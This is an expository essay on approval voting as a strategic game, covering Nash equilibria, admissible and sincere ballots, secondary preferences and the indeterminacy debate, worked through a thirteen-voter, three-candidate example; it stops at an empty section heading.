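# Predicting approval votes: the many Nash equilibria of approval voting and the secondary preferences that select among them

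## Approval voting as a game

Approval voting elects one winner from several candidates. Each voter marks as many names as they like, each mark counts as one vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Voters do not rank the names they mark and cannot give a candidate more than one vote. The Mathematical Association of America and the American Statistical Association adopted the method for their own elections in the 1980s. Fargo, North Dakota, used it for city elections from 2020 until a state law banned it in 2025.

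In a plurality election, each voter names one candidate, so the obvious first guess from voters' rankings is that everyone names their favourite. Approval voting offers no such starting point, because a voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c* might sensibly mark *a* alone or both *a* and *b*. Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string*, quotes the political scientist Gary Cox's point that voters have so many ballots to choose from that their rankings alone do not predict which ballots they will cast or who will win.

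Robert Weber gave approval voting its name. In *Approval Voting* (1995), he recalls proposing the method as a graduate student at Cornell, after like-minded candidates split the vote in two New York elections in 1970 and 1971. Brams and Fishburn then worked out its mathematical properties for political scientists in *Approval Voting* (1978). Others reached the idea independently. Universal Workshop's pamphlet *Approval Voting*, first published in 1977, dates from 1968 according to its publisher.

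In a 1970 election for the United States Senate, James Buckley, a conservative, won with 39 percent of the vote against two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger with 37 percent and Charles Goodell with 24. Brams and Fishburn think it almost certain that a majority preferred either liberal to Buckley. They also report an estimate by Stratmann that under approval voting Goodell would have won with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each of the others. Such an estimate depends on how many of each candidate's supporters would have marked a second name, which a forecast has to supply because the plurality returns don't record it.

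### Voters, ballots and results

Game theory tries to fill the gap by treating the ballot as a move that voters choose for its effect on the result. Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, set the game up as follows. There is a finite set of voters and a finite set of candidates. Every voter has preferences over the candidates, and all voters choose their ballots at the same time. A ballot is any subset of the candidates, including the empty set and the full set. The score of a candidate *x* is the number of voters whose ballots contain *x*:

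s(*x*) = number of voters *i* with *x* in *B*ᵢ,

where *B*ᵢ is the ballot of voter *i*. The candidates with the highest score form the winning set, which usually has one member and has more when there is a tie.

With *m* candidates, a voter has 2ᵐ possible ballots. With three candidates there are eight: the blank ballot, three ballots with one name, three with two names, and one with all three. Marking every candidate raises every score by one, which has the same effect on the result as marking none, so only seven ballots differ in effect.

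Voters in this game care only about who wins, so an approval means nothing beyond adding one to a candidate's score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* instead describes approval voting as asking voters which candidates lie above a threshold of acceptance, and notes that the answer can't be derived from a ranking. Two people with identical rankings may find different numbers of candidates acceptable. If voters approve the candidates they find acceptable, a forecaster who has only their rankings lacks information needed to predict their votes. The game-theoretic approach assumes that voters' incentives can make up for this missing information.

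The game also needs a rule for breaking ties. Under one common rule, the tied candidate who comes first in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, wins. Under the other, a fair lottery gives each tied candidate an equal chance of winning.

Under the lottery, a forecaster needs to know more than voters' rankings, because voters must compare a certain winner with a gamble. Take a voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, and suppose that among the other voters *b* and *c* are level, with *a* one vote behind. The voter can make *b* the outright winner by marking both *a* and *b*, or create a three-way tie by marking *a* alone. Laslier and Sanver value a tie at the average of the voter's utilities (numerical measures of how good each winner would be) for the tied candidates. If those utilities are 10 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 0 for *c*, the tie is worth 6 and the voter does better with *b*. If *b*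 is worth only 3, the ranking is unchanged, but the tie is worth about 4.3 and the voter does better with the gamble. Under the alphabetical rule, the ranking is enough here, because the three-way tie elects *a*, which any voter with this ranking prefers.

A fixed order therefore suits a forecast from rankings alone, although it gives a small advantage to the candidate at the top of the order. Whichever tie-breaking rule a forecaster picks, they have to use it throughout. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, point out that earlier studies of strategic voters used different tie-breaking rules, so readers could not tell whether the rule or the voters' motives explained the differences in their findings.

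### An election with thirteen voters

The election to be predicted has three candidates and thirteen voters, and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the *a*-supporters) | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 3 (the *b*-supporters) | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 6 (the *c*-supporters) | *c* | *b* | *a* |

Each of the thirteen voters can cast any of eight ballots, so there are 8¹³ possible lists of ballots, or roughly 550 billion. The forecaster would like to narrow these to one list, or at least to a group of lists with the same winner.

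Comparing the candidates in pairs helps in judging the winners that a forecast produces. Candidate *b* beats *a* by 9 to 4, because the three *b*-supporters and the six *c*-supporters prefer *b*. Candidate *b* also beats *c* by 7 to 6, with the votes of the *a*-supporters and the *b*-supporters. This makes *b* the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate in a two-way majority vote. The same seven voters also prefer *a* to *c*, so *c* loses both of its contests by 7 to 6 and is the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses to every other candidate.

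Yet *c* has the most first choices and *b* has the fewest. If each voter could name only one candidate and named their favourite, *c* would win with six votes. The seven voters who like *c* least are a majority, but they would split their votes between *a* and *b*, much as the liberal majority seems to have done in New York in 1970.

Not every election has a Condorcet winner, since majority preferences can form a cycle, and theorists still dispute whether a Condorcet winner should always prevail. The main rival standard is the Borda count, which with three candidates gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. The dispute does not matter much for these thirteen voters, because *b* is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest Borda count, with 16 points to 12 for *c* and 11 for *a*. But approval voting uses neither standard to choose the winner, so this does not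 guarantee that *b* wins.

### Equilibrium and the pivotal voter

The standard tool for predicting play in a game is the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced it, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) states the assumption behind it, that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies. His theorem does not guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises.

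In approval voting, a pure Nash equilibrium is a list of ballots in which no voter can get a better result by changing only their own ballot. With thirteen voters, one can test a list by holding twelve ballots fixed, checking whether any other ballot would give the remaining voter a better result, and repeating this for each voter.

A voter is pivotal if they can change the result by changing their own ballot while everyone else's stays the same. Being pivotal is different from wanting to change the result, as a few lists of ballots show. Suppose the *a*-supporters mark only *a*, the *c*-supporters mark only *c*, and all three *b*-supporters mark *b*, with some of them also marking their second choice, *a*.

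| *b*-supporters who also mark *a* | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Winner, alphabetical rule | Equilibrium, alphabetical rule? | Equilibrium, fair lottery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 6 | *c* | yes | yes |
| one | 5 | 3 | 6 | *c* | no | no |
| two | 6 | 3 | 6 | *a* | yes | no |
| three | 7 | 3 | 6 | *a* | yes | yes |

When no *b*-supporter marks *a*, candidate *c* leads by two votes. The *a*-supporters and *b*-supporters all dislike this result, but none of them is pivotal, because one extra mark brings *a* only to five. A *c*-supporter is pivotal, since marking *a* instead of *c* would bring both candidates to five and the alphabetical rule would elect *a*. But *a* is the last choice of every *c*-supporter, so none of them will do this. No voter can gain by changing their ballot, so the list is an equilibrium, and it elects the Condorcet loser.

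If one *b*-supporter marks *a*, *c* leads by only one vote. Either of the other two *b*-supporters can then also mark *a*, which creates a tie at six and makes *a* win instead of *c*. Both prefer *a* to *c*, so this list is not an equilibrium.

With two such ballots, *a* and *c* tie, and the tie-breaking rule determines whether the list of ballots is an equilibrium. Under the alphabetical rule, *a* wins, and the remaining *b*-supporter cannot gain by voting differently because *b* is too far behind to win. Under a lottery, *c* has an even chance of winning, and the same voter can eliminate that chance by marking *a*.

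All four lists come from the same thirteen rankings. Two of them, the first and the last in the table, are equilibria under either tie-breaking rule, but they have different winners. At least two *b*-supporters would have to change their ballots together to get from one to the other, which Nash's assumption that voters act independently rules out. The equilibrium condition can test a given list of ballots, but it does not explain why we should expect the first list rather than the last, or how the voters would settle on either.

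### What a secondary preference adds

In the first list, *c* wins by two votes. If we set aside one *b*-supporter, the other twelve voters give *a* four votes, *b* two and *c* six. The *b*-supporter has eight possible ballots, and *c* wins whichever one they cast, so all eight are best replies. The voter must still cast one of them, even if it is blank, and the theory so far does not determine which.

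The difficulty also arises for voters who can change the outcome. Each *c*-supporter in the same list is pivotal, but only two of the eight possible ballots, *a* alone and *a* with *b*, would stop *c* from winning. The other six keep *c* in first place, so a theory in which voters care only about the winner cannot distinguish between them.

A secondary preference is a preference about one's own ballot that matters only when choosing between ballots that give the voter equally good results. A voter might prefer an honest ballot or a short one. Lee gives the usual reason for adding such preferences: analyses of strategic voting tend to find many equilibria, often unreasonable ones, and a rule for choosing among equally good ballots removes some of them.

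Elkind and colleagues, who study plurality voting, write the idea as a tiny bonus. In a form that carries over to approval ballots, a voter's total utility is

utility of the result + ε, if the ballot has the preferred feature,

and the utility of the result alone otherwise. They measure the utility of each candidate in whole numbers, so two different winners always differ by at least 1 for any voter, and they set ε below 1/*m* for *m* candidates. Under a fixed tie-breaking order the bonus can therefore never make up for a worse winner.

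The bonus is small, but it can affect who wins. Suppose the *b*-supporter in the example has a secondary preference for marking every candidate except the one they like least. This voter now marks *a* as well as *b*, and gives up nothing because *c* still wins. But *a* now has five votes instead of four, which makes the other two *b*-supporters pivotal. Neither could change the winner before, but now *a* wins if one of them adds *a*. If the first voter had instead preferred to submit a blank ballot, *a* would have stayed at four votes and neither of the other two could have changed the winner.

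## Why a ranking does not determine the ballot

Two ballots that do equally well against one set of votes may do differently against another. A voter who is unsure how the others will vote can therefore have a reason to choose between the two ballots even without a secondary preference. This reasoning eliminates six of the eight ballots open to each of the thirteen voters. Predicting which of the remaining two a voter will cast requires information that a ranking does not contain.

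### Sincere and admissible ballots

A ballot is sincere if, for every candidate it approves, it also approves everyone the voter likes more. For a voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, approving *a* and *b* is sincere, but approving *b* alone is not, because it skips *a*. To cast a sincere ballot, a voter chooses a cutoff in the ranking and approves only the candidates above it. With *m* strictly ranked candidates there are *m* + 1 cutoffs, including those that approve nobody and everybody.

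A ballot is admissible if no other ballot weakly dominates it, meaning that no other ballot gives the voter a result at least as good whatever the other voters do, and a better one in at least one case. Brams and Fishburn proved that, for a voter with strict preferences, the admissible ballots are exactly those that include the favourite and leave out the last choice. A vote for the favourite never hurts the voter, because it either helps the favourite win or has no effect. Similarly, a vote for the last choice never helps. A vote for a candidate in between may defeat someone worse or someone better, so neither approving nor omitting that candidate is always right.

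The voter can include or omit each of the *m* − 2 candidates ranked between their favorite and least favorite, so there are 2ᵐ⁻² admissible ballots. Of the *m* + 1 sincere ballots, the blank ballot and the ballot with every name are not admissible, so *m* − 1 ballots are both sincere and admissible.

| Candidates | All ballots | Sincere | Admissible | Sincere and admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
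| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| *m* | 2ᵐ | *m* + 1 | 2ᵐ⁻² | *m* − 1 |

With three candidates, every admissible ballot is sincere. A voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c* marks either *a* alone or both *a* and *b*. With four candidates, a voter who ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* can also cast an admissible ballot that is not sincere by marking *a* and *c* but not *b*.

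Brams and Fishburn describe a situation in which marking *a* and *c* is the best ballot. Suppose there are ten other voters. Some like *a* and *b* equally and mark both, and the rest like *c* and *d* equally and mark both. The voter expects one pair to lead the other by 6 to 4 but does not know which. A lottery breaks ties. If *a* and *b* lead, marking *a* and *c* makes *a* the outright winner, whereas marking *a* and *b* would leave them tied. If *c* and *d* lead, marking *a* and *c* elects *c* rather than *d*, the voter's last choice.

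Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, consider such cases rare enough to ignore and assume that all voters cast sincere ballots. According to Weber, a voter's best ballot is sincere if, for any two candidates, the ratio of their chances of being in a close race with a third candidate is the same whoever the third candidate is. The example with two pairs violates this condition, because *b* is likely to be close to *a* and *c* is likely to be close to *d*.

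None of this matters for the thirteen voters, who have only three candidates. Each now has two possible ballots instead of eight: their first choice alone, or their first and second choices together. The number of possible lists falls from about 550 billion to 2¹³, or 8,192. If *x* of the four *a*-supporters add *b*, *y* of the three *b*-supporters add *a*, and *z* of the six *c*-supporters add *b*, the scores are

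s(*a*) = 4 + *y*,  s(*b*) = 3 + *x* + *z*,  s(*c*) = 6.

That is a large reduction, but any of the three candidates can still win. The equilibria found earlier, some electing *c* and some *a*, contain only admissible ballots.

Requiring ballots to be admissible also adds an assumption to Nash equilibrium. A blank ballot is among a *b*-supporter's best replies when *c* leads by two votes, but it is not admissible, because marking *b* would give a better result against some other set of votes. A forecaster who rules it out assumes that voters guard against situations that do not arise in the equilibrium.

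### When to add the second choice

Take an *a*-supporter who will certainly mark *a* and is deciding whether to add *b*. The extra vote matters only if *b* is in a race for first place that one vote can decide. If the other candidate in that race is *c*, the vote can elect *b* instead of *c*, and the voter gains u(*b*) − u(*c*), the difference between the two utilities. If the other candidate is *a*, the vote can elect *b* instead of *a*, and the voter loses u(*a*) − u(*b*). In a close race between *a* and *c*, adding *b* changes nothing. Leaving aside three-way ties, the voter should add *b* when

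p(*bc*) × (u(*b*) − u(*c*)) > p(*ab*) × (u(*a*) − u(*b*)),

where p(*bc*) is the chance that the vote decides between *b* and *c*, and p(*ab*) is the chance that it decides between *a* and *b*.

This is the three-candidate case of a method Weber describes for any number of candidates. To decide whether to mark a candidate, the voter subtracts each rival's utility from the candidate's and multiplies the difference by the chance of a close race between the two. The voter marks the candidate if the sum of these products is positive. The sum is always positive for the favourite and negative for the last choice, in line with the rule for admissible ballots.

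Suppose the voter's utilities are 10 for *a*, 5 for *b* and 0 for *c*. The first row of the table uses close-race chances from one of Weber's examples, and the second row swaps two of them. All the chances are conditional on some pair of candidates being nearly tied.

| p(*ab*) | p(*ac*) | p(*bc*) | Expected gain from adding *b* | Expected loss from adding *b* | Better ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
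| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | *a* |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | *a* and *b* |

The voter's ranking and even utilities are the same in both rows, and only the voter's expectations differ. A voter who thinks *b* threatens *a* approves only *a*, while one who thinks *b* is needed to stop *c* approves both *a* and *b*.

Only the ratio of the two chances matters. A voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the election, but still does better by marking both *a* and *b* if a close race between *b* and *c* is seven times as likely as one between *a* and *b*. If both chances are exactly zero, as they are for many voters in the equilibria found so far, the two ballots are equally good and the voter needs a secondary preference to choose between them.

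### Approving everyone above average

Expectations would not matter if the voter thought all close races equally likely, because the chances would cancel out of the inequality. The voter would then add *b* when u(*b*) − u(*c*) is greater than u(*a*) − u(*b*), that is, when u(*b*) is more than halfway from u(*c*) to u(*a*). Weber's rule for any number of candidates is to approve everyone whose utility is above the unweighted average of the voter's utilities for all the candidates.

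| u(*a*) | u(*b*) | u(*c*) | Average | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | *a* and *b* |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | *a* |

Among the thirteen voters, this difference can change the winner. Suppose they all follow the rule and value their first choice at 10 and their last at 0. If they all value their second choice at 8, everyone marks two names and *b* wins with thirteen votes. If they all value it at 2, everyone casts a bullet vote (a ballot with one name) and *c* wins with six.

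Weber calls voting by this rule "sincere" because the voter ignores how others intend to vote. This is narrower than the definition above, because the rule picks out one ballot, whereas a voter with three candidates has two ballots that are both sincere and admissible. Weber has in mind elections such as those for officers of a professional society, whose members know little about how the others intend to vote. Before most public elections, though, polls give voters reason to think some close races are more likely than others.

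When some races are more likely to be close than others, that difference can outweigh the utilities. A voter with utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* would lose 2 if *b* won instead of *a* and gain 8 if *b* won instead of *c*. This voter leaves *b* out only when a close race between *a* and *b* is more than four times as likely as one between *b* and *c*. A voter with utilities of 10, 2 and 0 would lose 8 or gain 2, and so adds *b* only when a close race between *b* and *c* is more than four times as likely as one between *a* and *b*. To predict either ballot, a forecaster needs to know roughly how strongly the voter feels about *b* and which races the voter expects to be close.

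### Gary Cox and the two-seat district

Gary Cox, whose remark about rankings and ballots Lee quotes, studied the choice between casting one vote and two in *Strategic electoral choice in multi-member districts: Approval voting in practice?* (1984). According to *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016), Cox considered districts in which three candidates compete for two seats and each voter may cast up to two votes. Cox showed that a strategic voter supports either their favourite alone or their two favourites, depending on their own preferences and on how they expect others to vote.

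For the voter, such an election is very close to approval voting. The limit of two votes rules out only the ballot with all three names, which a strategic voter has no reason to cast. This leaves the same two ballots as in a single-seat approval election with three candidates, but here the two candidates with the most votes both win.

Laslier and Van der Straeten's theory, which covers any number of seats and candidates, helps to explain why a voter might not cast the second vote. In their model there is a tiny chance that officials record any given vote wrongly, so every result is possible but some are far less likely than others. An expected winner is most likely to lose their seat to the strongest expected loser, and an expected loser is most likely to take a seat from the weakest expected winner. The voter votes for each candidate they prefer to that candidate's most likely rival.

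For a voter who ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, the vote for *b* therefore depends on who *b*'s likeliest rival is.

| Expected third place | Expected second place | Likeliest rival of *b* for a seat | Best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | *a* or *b* | *c* | *a* and *b* |
| *b* | *c* | *c* | *a* and *b* |
| *b* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *a* | *b* or *c* | *a* | *a* |

In the last row, *b* looks sure to win a seat and *a* is at risk of not winning one. Approving *b* as well as *a* is then more likely to make *a* lose a seat than to keep *c* from winning one.

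This table leaves out the voter's utilities, although Cox found that preferences as well as expectations could matter. The utilities are unnecessary here because Laslier and Van der Straeten make voting errors extremely rare and assume that at least three votes separate any two candidates. One close race is then so much more likely than the others that the voter can ignore the rest, and knowing whom they prefer in that race is enough. When the chances of different close races are more similar, the voter has to weigh gains against losses, as in the inequality for a single seat. In both cases, a forecaster who has only the rankings would not know which ballot to predict.

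Cox returned to the subject in *Electoral equilibrium under approval voting* (1985). Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *Handbook on Approval Voting*, cite it among the early sources of arguments for the method. They also cite a 1987 work in which Cox analysed the effect of letting voters cast two votes in nineteenth-century England. In the two Cox papers that Lee discusses, voters choose their approval ballots from their own utilities, without regard to anyone else's strategy. Such voters resemble those who follow the above-average rule, and predicting their ballots would require knowing their utilities but not their expectations.

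### Voters who see only two levels

A voter's preferences do determine the ballot in one case, when they are two-level, or dichotomous. Such a voter sorts the candidates into a better group and a worse group and is indifferent within each. Every candidate is then either a favourite or a last choice, so there is nobody in between to decide about. Brams and Fishburn showed that this voter has exactly one admissible ballot, which approves everyone in the better group. That ballot is best whatever the other voters do, so the voter's expectations about them don't affect it.

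If all voters are like this, the winner is predictable too. Voters who prefer *x* to *y* mark *x* but not *y*, and voters who are indifferent mark both or neither. The score of *x* minus the score of *y* is therefore the number of voters who prefer *x* minus the number who prefer *y*. A candidate with the highest score loses no two-way contest, and if there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins the election. Brams and Fishburn proved that approval voting is the only single-ballot method without ranking that guarantees this.

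If the *a*-supporters and *b*-supporters cared only about stopping *c*, for instance, and the *c*-supporters cared only about electing *c*, only one of the 8,192 lists would remain. The seven *a*- and *b*-supporters would mark both *a* and *b*, and the six *c*-supporters would mark *c*. *a* and *b* would tie at seven votes, and the alphabetical rule would elect *a*.

The guarantee of a single admissible ballot no longer holds once voters distinguish three levels of preference. Brams and Fishburn proved that no method of this kind leaves such voters, or those with more levels, only one admissible ballot in every case, and they described the picture as less clear when preferences don't have just two levels. But they thought that many voters would make few distinctions when there are few candidates. Even a voter who ranks three candidates strictly has only sincere ballots to choose between under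 approval voting, whereas under plurality voting the same voter might have to abandon their favourite.

Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, objected that the method's most impressive properties all rest on the two-level assumption, which he called contrived and empirically unlikely. When voters have more than two levels of preference, he argued, the existence of several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". He also showed that approval voting need not elect a Condorcet winner when voters reason strategically about one another. Under one condition it may always elect one, but some voters must then vote for candidates they disapprove of.

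Laslier and Sanver explain that Niemi distinguished between approving of a candidate and voting for one, and complained that Brams and Fishburn's definition of sincerity covers only the vote. A *c*-supporter may find *b* unacceptable and still mark both *b* and *c*, because they expect a close race between *a* and *b*. The ballot counts as sincere because it skips no one the voter likes more than *b*, but the voter does not approve of *b* in any ordinary sense. Laslier and Sanver reply that this problem is not specific to approval voting. If judgements of acceptability are largely independent of rankings, any behaviour based on rankings may produce results that have little to do with those judgements.

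Niemi is right that the strong guarantees require voters' preferences to have only two levels, as Brams and Fishburn's own theorems show. How many real voters have such preferences is an empirical question. The guarantees do not apply to the thirteen voters, because they rank all three candidates without ties.

### Indeterminacy or responsiveness

A second dispute began four years later, when Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) asked in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* what results are possible if voters keep their rankings fixed and vary only how many names they mark. They called a method completely indeterminate if, for some set of rankings, it can produce every order of finish without ties. With three candidates there are six such orders.

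Saari and Van Newenhizen give an example with fifteen voters. Six rank the candidates *A*, *C*, *B*; five rank them *B*, *C*, *A*; and four rank them *C*, *B*, *A*. If each voter approves their top one or two candidates, *A* always gets 6 votes, *B* gets between 5 and 9, and *C* gets between 4 and 15, so any of the three can win. They also state that any election outcome is attainable, which is slightly too strong for this example. *A* cannot finish first, *C* second and *B* third without ties, because *C* would need fewer than 6 votes but more than *B*'s minimum of 5. Doubling each group makes this order possible, since *A* then gets 12 votes while *C* can get 11 and *B* 10.

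The small slip does not affect their general theorem. They proved that with three or more candidates, every method that offers voters more than one way to have the same ranking counted is completely indeterminate. Besides approval voting, this includes cumulative voting, in which voters may divide several votes among the candidates as they like, and versions of the Borda count that let voters leave part of their ranking blank. For some sets of rankings, approval ballots can produce any order of the candidates even though the majorities in all the two-way contests put them in one consistent order.

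Saari and Van Newenhizen thought this disqualified approval voting as a reform. The standard Borda count produces only one result from each set of rankings. In the fifteen-voter example, it ranks *C* first, *B* second and *A* last, matching the majorities in the two-way contests.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, accepted that one set of rankings could lead to many results but considered this a virtue. Voters with the same ranking can differ in how much they like their second choice, and approval voting lets them express the difference. On this view, the results vary because the ballots carry information about voters' utilities that rankings leave out, and this information improves the choice of winner. Brams and his coauthors also argued, with data from a then-recent election, that the Borda count is highly vulnerable to voters who misreport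 their rankings.

In their reply, *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) complained that their critics had not weighed this benefit against its costs. They argued that most sets of rankings lead to an indeterminate result, that small changes in voters' decisions can alter the outcome, and that a small maverick group could therefore decide an election. Two *b*-supporters could do so among the thirteen voters.

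Brams and Sanver later extended the defence, arguing that voters' judgements of who is acceptable, which rankings leave out, should take precedence over standards such as electing the Condorcet or Borda winner.

The case for responsiveness is strongest when voters follow the above-average rule, because a mark for the second choice then means that the voter rates that candidate closer to their first choice than to their last. The same mark is harder to interpret when voters also respond to expectations. The two *a*-supporters with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 cast different ballots even though they felt the same about all three candidates, so anyone who read their ballots as reports of intensity would be wrong about at least one of them.

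The case for indeterminacy also has a weakness, because Saari and Van Newenhizen show that a result can occur by letting each voter mark one name or two as the argument requires, without asking whether voters would have any reason to choose those ballots together. They acknowledge that identifying the most likely results would take a probability model, and that theories of strategic voting might help in some settings. But they warn that the conclusions of such theories have differed with their starting assumptions.

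According to Laslier and Sanver, the participants in these disputes relied on intuitions about voters rather than observation, and made no connection with the work Cox was publishing in the same years. Cox's two-seat voters choose between casting one vote and two by considering how others will vote. Because the others are doing the same, the chances in each voter's inequality depend on everyone else's ballots, and models of equilibrium under uncertainty have to solve for the chances and the ballots together. In the simpler game without uncertainty, voters take one another's ballots as known, and most of the chances are zero.

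## Why almost any result can be an equilibrium

When voters know one another's ballots, most of them also know that their own ballot will not change the winner. A list of ballots is a Nash equilibrium if no voter could get a better result by changing only their own ballot. It is therefore an equilibrium whenever no voter can change the winner alone, which can happen whichever candidate wins.

### A lead of three votes

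By changing a ballot, a voter can take one vote from one candidate and give one to another, so the gap between any two candidates moves by at most two votes. If the leader is at least three votes ahead of every rival, they will still be at least one vote ahead after any single voter changes their ballot. No single voter can change the winner, so the list of ballots is an equilibrium under either tie-breaking rule.

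This argument doesn't depend on voters' preferences. If all thirteen voters mark only *c*, then *c* leads by thirteen votes and no voter can change the result alone, although seven of the thirteen like *c* least. Lee gives a more extreme example, in which three voters all rank *b* over *a* over *c* but mark only *c*. If one of them switches to *b*, *c* still wins by two votes to one, so the list is an equilibrium even though it elects the candidate all three like least. With three or more voters, any candidate can win in equilibrium this way.

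A lead of two votes is less secure. A single voter can turn it into a tie, but only if they marked the leader and not the runner-up, and then reverse both choices. They gain only if they prefer the result of the tie-break to a win for the leader. When all thirteen voters mark only their favourites, *c*'s two-vote lead is therefore safe, because the only voters who could each erase it alone are those whose favourite is *c*.

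Laslier and Sanver conclude that Nash equilibrium is "of little help" for understanding approval voting and most other voting rules. They write that almost every list of ballots is an equilibrium, apart from ties and near-ties, and that every candidate wins in at least one equilibrium except in degenerate cases. Their conclusion is strongest for large electorates, where margins of one or two votes are rare.

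Some of these equilibria would also survive changes by several voters at once. *Existence of Multilateral Nash Equilibria for Families of Games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) defines a *k*-lateral equilibrium, in which no member of any group of *k* players can gain when the group changes its strategies together. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is 1-lateral. In one of the paper's examples, an odd number of people vote to choose a leader from among themselves, and each wants the post. If thirteen people all vote for the same person, any six of them can switch and that person still wins with seven votes. Similarly, when all thirteen voters mark only *c*, all seven who rank *c* last would have to change their ballots together to defeat *c*.

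### Counting the equilibria

A ballot that approves the voter's last choice is not admissible, so a forecaster can dismiss the list with thirteen votes for *c*. Excluding all inadmissible ballots leaves 8,192 lists.

In these lists, *a* gets four votes plus one for each *b*-supporter who adds *a*, *b* gets three plus one for each of the other ten voters who adds *b*, and *c* always gets six.

To test whether a list of ballots is an equilibrium, we only need to check whether any voter would gain by adding or dropping their second choice. We can ignore inadmissible ballots because whenever one would give a voter a better result, some admissible ballot would do at least as well. The test works differently depending on which candidate wins.

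Candidate *c* wins when *a* and *b* each have five votes or fewer. The *c*-supporters are then content, and everyone else wants to stop *c*. If *b* has five votes, some *a*-supporter has not marked *b* and can elect *b* by marking it. If *a* has five votes, two *b*-supporters have not marked *a*, and either can elect *a*. So in any equilibrium where *c* wins, *a* and *b* each have at most four votes, which means that no *b*-supporter marks *a* and at most one of the other ten voters marks *b*. This allows one list with no second choices and ten with a single extra vote for *b*, for a total of 11 equilibria.

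Candidate *a* wins with six or seven votes, provided *b* has no more than *a*. If the two are tied, a *b*-supporter who approved *a* can withdraw that approval and elect *b*, so in equilibrium *b* must be at least one vote behind.

- When *a* has six votes, there are three ways to choose the two *b*-supporters who add *a*. At most two of the other ten voters can add *b*, in 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 ways. This gives 3 × 56 = 168 equilibria.
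- When *a* has seven votes, all three *b*-supporters add *a*, and at most three of the other ten voters can add *b*. This gives 56 + 120 = 176 equilibria.

Together these make 344.

Candidate *b* wins with at least six votes and more votes than *a*. If *b* would still win after losing one vote, the list is always an equilibrium. Otherwise, whether it is an equilibrium depends on who would win instead. When *a* has at most five votes, *c* would win, so any *c*-supporter who has marked *b* would drop the mark. The list is then an equilibrium only if all the extra votes for *b* come from *a*-supporters. When *a* has six or seven votes, *a* would win, so the extra votes must all come from *c*-supporters.

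| *b*-supporters who add *a* | Ways to choose them | Choices by the other ten voters that leave *b* a vote to spare | Equilibrium choices that leave *b* no vote to spare | Equilibria electing *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none or one | 4 | 848 | 4 | 4 × 852 = 3,408 |
| two | 3 | 638 | 15 | 3 × 653 = 1,959 |
| three | 1 | 386 | 6 | 392 |

These add up to 5,759, which brings the total for all three winners to 6,114.

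| Winner | Lists with this winner | Equilibria | One of the equilibria | Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 914 | 344 | only the three *b*-supporters add their second choice | 7, 3, 6 |
| *b* | 7,054 | 5,759 | only the four *a*-supporters add their second choice | 4, 7, 6 |
| *c* | 224 | 11 | nobody adds a second choice | 4, 3, 6 |
| Total | 8,192 | 6,114 | | |

About three-quarters of the lists are equilibria, and every candidate can win in one of them.

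*b* wins in 94 percent of the equilibria, but also in 86 percent of all the lists, whether or not they are equilibria, because ten of the thirteen voters rank *b* second. Either percentage can be read as the probability that *b* wins only if all the lists are equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin to decide whether to approve their second choice. Nothing in the theory supports that assumption. If voters seldom approve a second candidate, the few lists that elect *c* may be the ones likely to occur.

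In some elections, restricting voters to admissible ballots does prevent a candidate from winning. Laslier and Sanver report a test, due to Brams and Sanver, for elections in which everyone casts a sincere and admissible ballot. Candidate *x* cannot even tie for first place if, for some rival *y*, more voters rank *y* first and *x* last than prefer *x* to *y*. Otherwise *x* can. Among the thirteen voters, four rank *a* first and *c* last, three rank *b* first and *c* last, and six prefer *c* to both. Candidate *c* can win because the seven voters who rank *c* last are split between *a* and *b*, and neither group outnumbers the six. If all seven ranked *a* first, *a* would always get at least seven votes and *c* could never win.

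### Indifference

In 5,879 of the 6,114 equilibria, none of the thirteen voters can change the winner by adding or dropping their second choice, so each would do equally well with their other admissible ballot. These are all 11 that elect *c*, 176 of those that elect *a*, and the 5,692 in which *b* has a vote to spare.

Laslier and Sanver call equilibria of this kind degenerate because the voters lose nothing by deviating. An equilibrium usually helps explain behaviour because a player who deviates loses something. A driver keeps to the right when everyone else does because driving on the left would cause a crash. A voter who is not pivotal has no such reason to cast one ballot rather than another.

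Indifferent voters can also move the election from one result to another. Suppose every voter approves two candidates, so that *a* has seven votes, *b* has thirteen and *c* has six. Five *c*-supporters then drop *b*, one after another. None of them changes the winner, but together they reduce *b* to eight votes. This lets any *a*-supporter elect *a*, the *c*-supporters' last choice, by dropping *b* too and creating a tie at seven.

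### Coordination and the Burr dilemma

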